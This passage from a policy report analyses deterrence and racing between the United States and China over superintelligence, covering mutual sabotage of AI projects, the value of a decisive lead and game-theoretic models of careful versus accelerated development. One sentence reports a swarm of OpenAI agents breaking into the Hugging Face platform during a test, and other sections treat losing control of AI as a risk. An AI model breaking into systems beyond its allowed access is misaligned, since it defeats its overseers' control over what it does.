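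Hendrycks and Khoja argue that full automation of AI research is a useful red line, and that deterrence does not require precise red lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise enforce vague standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, including one drawn at "AGI", are too vague, but think that talks, and if necessary early acts of sabotage, can clarify the rest. Delaney similarly points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that nobody would shoot.

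These examples show that a threat can work without a precise threshold. They are less help with salami slicing, because each involves an event, such as a power cut or a jet in the wrong airspace, that the deterring state would notice and have to decide how to handle. The automation of AI research may involve no such event. Abecassis expects AI to speed up researchers' work smoothly over time, and a government could watch this for years without knowing when to object.

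A more visible trigger would solve part of the problem, and the two camps are closer on this than their exchange suggests. The defender of MAIM in the comments proposed that a state could threaten any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Abecassis wants red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. B could monitor these without first getting inspectors into A's laboratories, which would also break the circle. But such a line would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI, so A would be giving up much more than a bid for dominance. Abecassis acknowledges that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

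### The temptation to finish first

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat would stop A. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, they argue that A would lose its project whether it gave the project up or carried on and was sabotaged by B, so the threat gives A little reason to stop.

As a rough illustration, suppose that reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 more to A than stopping, and that the attempt uses resources worth 5. Sabotage alone then deters A only if it works more than 95 per cent of the time. If it works 90 per cent of the time, A still has a one in ten chance of gaining 100, which is worth 10, or twice the resources it would use. If B could also impose a penalty of about 6 every time it stopped the project, a success rate of 90 per cent would be enough.

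Deterrence theorists call the threat to make an action fail "denial" and the threat to inflict further harm "punishment". The lower rungs of the ladder work by denial. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier copy of a model and repair or replace damaged computers. B would then have to threaten punishment, perhaps by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which is more likely to lead to war. Abecassis reports that in a few unofficial tabletop exercises on this subject, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret and both kept going at a slower pace, which fits the calculation.

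A cautious government might give up sooner than a calculation of the average outcome would suggest. Abecassis notes that leaders who dislike risk may decline a gamble that looks good on average, particularly if losing would waste an enormous investment or start an escalation. But fear could also make them continue, if they thought stopping would leave them at the mercy of a rival that had not stopped.

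The prospect of sabotage may even encourage A to hurry. Mazarr points out that if A reaches superintelligence before B attacks, A could use the new system to prevent the attack. B's leverage shrinks as A progresses and disappears when A succeeds, so A has a reason to make the last stage short and secret. If B's leaders understand this, they have a reason to attack earlier, while the evidence against A is still weak.

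Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if A keeps going. Hardening a project against sabotage takes money and effort away from research, so the threat slows A down whether or not B acts on it. If B threatens only the riskiest methods, A may choose safer ones. And if A refuses inspections and presses on despite mild sabotage, B learns that A's intentions are hostile. They also argue that in most projections, months or years pass between the start of automated research and superintelligence, which is enough time to respond. They do not believe that A would continue at any cost if it expected such a strong response.

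This is a good defence of sabotage as a way to slow A down, but a weaker defence of MAIM as deterrence. A determined state that loses six months will still be determined, and it will have learned where its defences are weak. The claim about timing is important because a year would let B escalate one step at a time, while a few weeks might force it to start with some of its most severe measures. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if automated research were too fast to serve as a red line, states could agree on earlier ones with wider margins, but this would require the inspections that states do not yet have.

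### Hair-trigger suspicion

Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity, because neither could be sure when the critical moment had come. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that with poor intelligence, B could miss a real breakthrough, or sabotage something harmless and start a needless conflict. Reducing the chance of one mistake increases the chance of the other, unless B's intelligence improves.

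Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, not to their proposal. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, and that talks, inspections and a known ladder of responses would make such attacks less likely.

They are right if governments already see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Two states that will spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway are better off discussing it. The argument is weaker if governments do not yet see it that way. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war even though it is bad for safety. If so, a campaign to convince Washington and Beijing that AI progress can justify sabotage would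 spread the fear it is meant to manage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift towards accepting such disruption as self-defence. Rehman and colleagues call the threats "unilateral and coercive", and A's government might well agree.

The measures that would reduce the suspicion also require each side to reveal its projects and leave them vulnerable. A state that fears an attack will be reluctant to do either, so the proposal may work best between rivals who already trust each other a little.

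### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

B's threat is also weak if A can deter B from acting on it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, in which the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could risk that response, and a missile strike on a data centre would be more dangerous still. China's leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence to the risks of an attack.

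Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning to show that vague red lines can work. But if such a warning has deterred rivals from attacking American infrastructure, it might also deter them from attacking American data centres, which MAIM would require them to do. Their comparison with Iran has a similar problem, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The reply does not address this directly. Its best answer is the escalation ladder itself, since states already hack one another without starting wars, and deniable sabotage gives the victim a reason to show restraint. That makes the mild threats credible, but they are also the least likely to stop a determined rival.

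### Whether MAIM already describes the world

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Hendrycks and Schmidt were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that they "expect it will become the default regime". Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should, because critics and supporters had often conflated the two.

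As a description of the present, the claim is mostly about what states are able to do. They can spy on and damage one another's AI projects, and, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies need little excuse to prepare for this. Deterrence also requires A to expect sabotage and change its plans because of it. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that governments treated training AI models as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Abecassis asked that year why nobody had seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Part of the reason might be that sabotage is kept secret, but a threat cannot deter A if A does not know about it.

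In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that if states do not coordinate, they may by default end up threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They think the stability of this arrangement would depend on whether each side could see and disrupt the other's projects.

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the prediction is to come true, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this happens.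 On the same figures, there is about a 17 per cent chance that China's attacks cause that delay and the United States does not back down, which is where the danger of escalation would be greatest. These are one researcher's judgements, and the first depends heavily on what Chinese leaders come to believe about AI.

The published exchange includes no Chinese official or scholar, so its accounts of Beijing's view are inferred. According to Mazarr's essay, most reports on official thinking agree that Chinese experts do not see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and value the wide use of AI as much as having the most powerful models. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with these views has little reason to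 issue the threats that MAIM predicts. It might also be slow to notice that the United States was about to pull far ahead, and then have to react in a hurry.

Most of the arrangements meant to steady the relationship are also missing. Ferguson (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. The channel for talks that their leaders ordered in May is a start, but the two countries are still far from agreeing on red lines and inspections. If they threaten each other's projects soon, they will probably do so without most of the safeguards that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend.

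Two of the RAND critics published alternatives to MAIM in 2026 instead of trying to repair it. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

The United States could also refuse to be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens those projects, and hides their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would also keep a decisive American victory possible.

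## The case for getting a decisive lead first

MAIM would stop any state from pulling far ahead in AI, but many American writers want the United States to pull far ahead, alone or with other democracies. They think a close race is the most dangerous kind, and that peace would be safest if the lead were so large that no rival could hope to catch up or gain anything by fighting.

### What a large lead would buy

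Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first full statement of this view in *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated AI research to pack decades of military progress into a few years, so a country that reached superintelligence a year or two before its rivals might outclass them as badly as the American-led coalition outclassed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was decades ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed much of the Iraqi army while losing few of its own soldiers. Aschenbrenner thought even the rivals' nuclear forces might not protect them.

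Attacking a country with that kind of lead would be hopeless, but Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for other reasons. If two countries go through an intelligence explosion a few weeks apart, neither can risk stopping to check whether its systems are safe. A country with a comfortable lead can use some months of it to work on alignment, and it can also offer its rival terms. Once China's leaders saw that they could not win, the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

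The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, turned the goal into a plan for government in January 2025. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the US president, recommends several parallel programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. One would put a large AI cluster on a military base in the Washington area, under a general. The memo promises "dominance for the next century". (Two months later Schmidt co-signed the MAIM paper, which warns against a Manhattan Project for AI.)

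Later versions of the argument have a more modest goal. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. The lead would come from an advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. More computing power allows more experiments, and Anthropic expects the advantage to compound as AI does more of the research. The company would benefit commercially from the tighter limits it recommends on Chinese competitors.

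*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that a group of democracies should hold the lead together. In its financial model, how quickly a data centre starts running matters more than electricity prices or taxes. A one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American centre about $550 million, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. Such a project takes about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany, so the paper calls for faster permits and grid connections, and for partners to share energy, capital and supply chains.

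They say they want to improve democracies' relative position in AI, not speed up AI progress overall. That answers people who worry that AI is moving too fast for safety, but it would not reassure China, because rivals fear losing relative power.

### Spending the lead on caution

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote the essay in September, after a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He thought AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress sharply since the summer.

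His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Amodei wants to limit the slowdown so that the United States keeps its lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his limit as a rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that even if Chinese projects avoided the alignment risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. He fears a rival having AI that it can control, and a Chinese official could have the same fear about American projects.

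The rule makes the length of the lead very important, and the present lead is short. If the United States is nine months ahead, the top of the recent estimates, and slows down by a year, it ends up three months behind. Even a nine-month slowdown would use up the lead that was supposed to deter an attack and win good terms, and the two countries would enter the most dangerous stage with neither ahead. Amodei himself described the danger of this in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, saying that if the two sides were level, it would be completely rational for both to keep pushing ahead.

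In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that measuring the American lead in months understates it. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, having more computing power becomes like having more researchers, so a country with that advantage could slow down and still go faster later. Parrack considers some ways this could fail, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs apart, export controls collapsing, or the United States losing its lead by accident.

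Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the lead is far too short by any count, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which only an international agreement could provide. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try hard for a deal with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing, which is close to Amodei's rule.

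### How a rival might react while the lead grows

Supporters of a lead mostly expect China to compete harder. Aschenbrenner thought China would steal American algorithms and try to build more data centres and power stations than the United States. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories exploiting loopholes in export controls and training on the outputs of American models. SCSP wants protection against theft and sabotage but does not discuss an open attack.

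Fearon's condition for a preventive attack partly supports the case for getting a decisive lead first. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that B puts nine-tenths of its weight on the future and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting, win or lose. Suppose also that B expects A's AI to leave it with nothing. B will then attack only if its chance of winning a war today is above 20 per cent. Below that, even a very bad peace is better for B than fighting, so a lead that has already pushed B's chances below 20 per cent would keep the peace.

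The danger is in gaining the lead. B's chances may be 50 per cent at the start, and most of their decline would come at once in the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expected. A shift that sudden can provoke an attack. Amodei's slower pace would be safer in this respect.

Nuclear weapons help A, the leader, because B has to fear retaliation if it attacks. But B has nuclear weapons too, and A's lead would be decisive only if its AI could defeat them. It might be able to, since only A would have the AI. That prospect would also give B's leaders a reason to act while their own deterrent still worked.

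According to a March 2025 FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites, Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs to keep up with China, but thinks an overwhelming lead could make China think it was running out of time to act.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere, partly to avoid a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage Western projects. But he would make the offer once the United States was clearly going to win, and by then China's best time to attack would have passed. To prevent an attack, the offer would have to come earlier, when China still had some hope of winning and would demand more. China would also have to believe the offer, and the bigger the American lead,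 the less China could do if the United States later broke its promises.

Anthropic thinks that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that pressure is necessary but argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib would instead have the United States use threats to encourage a deal under which both countries slow down. A lead may therefore be more useful for getting a mutual slowdown than for getting China to accept second place.

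The coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would also change the targets by spreading data centres across many countries. The data centres would be harder to destroy in a single attack, but some would be close to hostile forces. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United Arab Emirates first among places to build, but sixth in their scenario of a prolonged war in the region.

The country in the lead might also attack. SCSP's memo asks the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals have turned into weapons against the United States, and gives autonomous cyberattack systems as an example. Any Chinese AGI could probably carry out cyberattacks, so American officials might conclude that almost any Chinese AGI fit that description. A country that thinks its safety depends on staying ahead has a reason to attack whenever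 a rival is about to catch up. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of preventive attack more likely.

### If China were ahead

American planning for losing the AGI race gives some idea of how a great power thinks when it expects to lose. Jacob Stokes's CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* does not assume that the first country to build AGI will dominate. That country's government would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence by finding valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and it may sometimes fail.

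Stokes describes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

A country could build AGI first and still lose power because it could not control the system, or because the economic disruption destabilised its politics. The advantage could also go to whichever country uses AI more effectively. A lead of several months in the best model may then matter less than Aschenbrenner supposed. Stokes adds that AGI's arrival may be gradual or hard to observe, in which case neither government would know for certain who was ahead.

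Even so, Stokes wants the United States to prepare to stop China. Besides the exercise on when and how to intervene, the report's executive summary recommends getting ready to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China builds it first. The summary does not mention military strikes, but Stokes said at an online event that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, such as bombing Chinese data centres.

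Press accounts conflated the call to consider strikes with a report calling for drills. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is about strikes, while the summary beneath it is about the report. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, does attribute a passage on strikes to the report, but that passage warns that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. An article on the Chinese site China.com, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), said that an American think tank had openly discussed bombing China's data centres, and it called the idea extremely reckless.

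Stokes, a former White House official, thinks the United States should consider attacking a Chinese project that is about to succeed. Supporters of an American lead can hardly assume that nobody in Beijing is thinking about attacking an American project in the same position. Stokes does not speak for the government, though, and planning for an attack is very different from ordering one.

### Kreps's case for a faster, more open race

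The political scientist Sarah Kreps also thinks that speed could make the world safer. Her reason is that a quicker transition to AGI would leave less time for governments to misjudge their rivals, not that one side would win. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the danger comes from the years before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have built, what they intend or where their red lines are. Governments then assume the worst and may decide to strike before they fall behind.

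Kreps would combine speed with moderate openness. Developers could keep their designs and data secret, but would publish enough about test results and computing power for other governments to follow their progress. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If rival governments got similar forecasts from their systems, they would be less likely to blunder into a war neither wanted.

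Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and because the pace and complexity of change make international crises likely. Kreps also assumed much slower progress, with full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Amodei's account of progress in 2026 is much closer to Brundage's forecast. If ambiguity will last only a year or two anyway, shortening it gains little.

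Some invented numbers show the trade-off. If each year of ambiguity brings a 2 per cent chance of war by miscalculation, the risk is about 18 per cent over ten years and 6 per cent over three. Shortening the period from ten years to three is then worthwhile unless the sharper shift in power adds more than about 12 percentage points to the risk of a preventive war. Openness does not remove the risk of preventive war, since B may attack because it can see how close A is.

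Kreps's proposal also fits badly with pursuing a decisive lead. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. Publishing enough to calm a rival may help it catch up, and she acknowledges that a country could be at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic weapons, which gave it the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner hoped for. Some people wanted to use that lead to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless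 it accepted international control of the bomb. Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately favoured a showdown before the Soviets had their own bomb. Some of the most public calls came only in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In a speech that year, the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested that Americans should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

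President Truman rejected preventive war on principle, and the American public had just been through a world war. The military case was also weak. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, with few bombers able to carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a Soviet surrender or prevent the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. In Fearon's terms, the cost of war was high and victory was far from certain. There also seemed to be no hurry, because American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union exploded one in August 1949.

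The United States gained very little in negotiations from its nuclear monopoly. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, since they had no reason to trust the United States to disarm later, and the plan failed. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and a few months later Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but Stalin kept up the blockade for almost a year, until an airlift had defeated it. The bomb may have helped deter an invasion of Western Europe, though nobody has shown that Stalin planned one.

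A supporter of an AI lead could reply that it would differ from the American one, because the United States built bombs slowly in a few factories, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI system onto every chip it owns. Anthropic expects armies to field new AI capabilities within weeks rather than years. If so, an AI leader would not have to wait for its arsenal to grow. But it would still need drones, missiles and factories, and Stokes's doubts about turning AGI into power apply to those.

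The American nuclear monopoly is a more encouraging precedent for how the weaker side reacts. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end it. Stalin gave the bomb top priority after Hiroshima, and his scientists used stolen plans to build a close copy of the weapon used on Nagasaki. Aschenbrenner expected China to react in much the same way. But China can reach American data centres with missiles and cyberattacks, whereas Stalin had no practical way to attack the American nuclear plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

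## The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race for superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. It accepts what supporters of racing believe about superintelligence and concludes that, if those beliefs are true, racing is far too dangerous. China's ability to hit American data centres is central to the argument.

### An argument from the racers' own beliefs

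The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual progress with their own projects. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The case also assumes that governments understand all this and put their survival first, since a government that saw nothing special in superintelligence would not race for it.

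The same beliefs give China a reason to attack. If Chinese leaders know that an American project will soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they will see it as a threat to their survival, and they can only stop it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think China's leaders might attack even if they didn't want a nuclear war. They might gamble that a limited cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear attack would wipe out the American lead without provoking full retaliation, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

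They consider three ways the United States might race without running this risk:

- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no defensive reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. They think this is unlikely to work, because a rival could monitor the project's energy use, supply chains, buildings and staff.
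- China might hold back because it expected to win. That would take a very close race, with no spare time for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. The United States gains no lasting lead if China can steal American models, but China is more tempted to attack if it can't steal them.

The weakest step in the argument concerns a China that has not yet recognized the importance of advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman assume that states only want to avoid being dominated. A more ambitious American government might race because nobody was trying to stop it, and even a defensive one might want to get far ahead before China recognized what was at stake. Either government would be gambling that China would not realize this partway through the race, when its leaders would have little time to consider anything but an attack.

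### What is left when AI is controllable

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing creates three dangers: war, losing control of the AI system, and concentrating power at home. They argue that the very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead is also the kind most likely to outrun methods of control. This report assumes that AI can be controlled, so only a residual risk of losing control remains.

The risk of concentrated power remains, and obedient AI could make it worse. Anyone who commands a system that can overpower foreign armies, whether a company, a project leader or a group of security officials, could use it in a coup. Katzke and Futerman want such a system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. An AI that simply obeyed the people in charge would not refuse. This is a strong objection to racing in the name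 of democracy, but it is less likely to stop governments from racing, because the decision-makers may expect to hold the controls.

*Against racing to AGI* lists five catastrophic risks and argues that technical alignment by itself removes only one, the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. The other four include preventive war and the misuse of aligned AI. The paper adds that it takes time to reach the political agreements needed to keep the loser of a race from starting a war, and racing uses up that time.

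If AI can be controlled, the case against racing rests mostly on the danger of war. Whether that danger is a strong enough reason not to race depends on what a state would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect.

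That low threshold depends on a lone racer getting only 2. Racing alone looks better to a state that doesn't fear losing control of its AI. If racing alone were worth 8, a state would hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival holding back was more than one-third. If it were worth more than 10, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

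The prospect of an attack is the main thing that could still keep the value of racing alone below 10. The conclusion therefore holds if states would attack, but restraint then depends on something very like MAIM. Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because they think no informed state would want to build superintelligence if its rivals weren't building it. This is plausible while governments fear their own AI, but much less plausible once they can control it.

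Another of their examples shows how much the ability to control AI changes the calculation. A government sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it can control the system, the chance of disaster falls to almost nothing. If it also considers war equally bad, only a risk of war above 20 per cent would then stop it from building.

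### Whether a rival would really attack

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that it would. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they are unsure that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one running a shopping website.

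Rendall and colleagues still don't dismiss the possibility. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed from Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. The precedent only partly supports their argument, since President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. He also had photographs of the missiles, and an intelligence explosion might not produce evidence that clear.

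A race could also lead to war without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. A weaker nuclear state that was falling behind might automate its launch decisions to make sure it could retaliate. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Controllable AI would not remove this danger, because the machine would be following its owners' orders.

Rendall and colleagues believe the United States and China can still avoid a race, because China does not yet appear bent on one. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. Technology companies do much of the lobbying,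 and they have an interest in the outcome. American policy has been inconsistent, since the government has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The qualification "in public" matters because a secret Chinese project might produce the same public behaviour. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, American racing could create the rival it is meant to beat, because China may feel compelled to race if the story is widely believed.

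### Speed as a cause of crisis

Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, worries about the pace of AI progress even if people have perfect control of their systems. One of the crises he describes is a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other at machine speed and escalate before anyone understands what is happening. This could happen even if each system followed its instructions exactly. No war has started this way, but commanders will be tempted to automate if they expect their rivals to.

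Speed also makes attacks on a rival more tempting. The United States and the Soviet Union took many years to develop the ideas, military talks and confidence-building measures that made the Cold War more stable. Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a government might believe it was close to a point of no return and attack based on incomplete information.

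Racing also weakens the assumption that AI will be controllable. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but outside testing by then typically lasted days or weeks. Competition will do little harm to alignment if alignment takes little time and few resources, but if it takes longer, racing states may build systems that they mistakenly believe they can control.

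### A model in which two countries choose their speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when racing is in a country's interest. In its model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, the expected harm from riskier AI.

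For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2:

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop carefully | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 74 for it, 26 for the other | 44 for it, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. When c is 40, a country that trusts its rival prefers to be careful. It will still accelerate if it expects its rival to, because it will suffer the shared harm anyway. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is:

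(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is careful, which is 24 in this example. If c is larger than 24, both careful development and a race can be stable. A country should then be careful only if the chance that its rival will be careful is greater than 24 divided by c, or 60 per cent when c is 40.

Abraham and colleagues define c broadly to include uncontrolled AI, misuse and instability between great powers, so making AI controllable would reduce c but not eliminate it. They treat c as independent of A − B, but mention that the two might be linked. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the two are linked, because a more decisive advantage gives the loser a stronger reason to attack.

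Even a small added risk of war could then discourage racing. Suppose a war would reduce each country's payoff by 400, five times the gap between winning and losing the race. If acceleration raised the chance of war by 6 percentage points, it would add 24 to c and cancel the gain from racing. Someone could therefore agree with Burdette and Demelash that war is unlikely and still oppose racing if it made war a few percentage points more likely.

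In a version of the model with repeated rounds, cooperation is easier to arrange while AGI seems distant. AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. When c is 10, each country sticks to one strategy, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in a given round, careful development is stable if it earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 14 more. Even when AGI seems distant, careful development has to be more profitable in the short run, and the competition Brundage describes suggests that it often isn't.

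The model can't be used to justify a complete halt, because in it somebody builds AGI even when both countries are careful. A rival that fears the winner's power could also attack a careful project.

### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much better it is to win. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states suffer a harm of C. A state that pauses can still win later and will keep control of its system. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The paper bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

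With its terms rearranged, their condition for pausing when the rival also pauses is:

P′ × r × (1 + C) ≥ W × (P′ − P)

P is the state's chance of winning if it pauses, P′ is its chance if it races, and r is the risk of losing control. The left side is the expected loss from racing, since a state that wins and then loses control gives up a prize worth 1 and also suffers C. The right side is the value of the better chance of winning that racing provides.

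For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, one of the paper's settings implies that racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The outcome then depends on C:

- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other.
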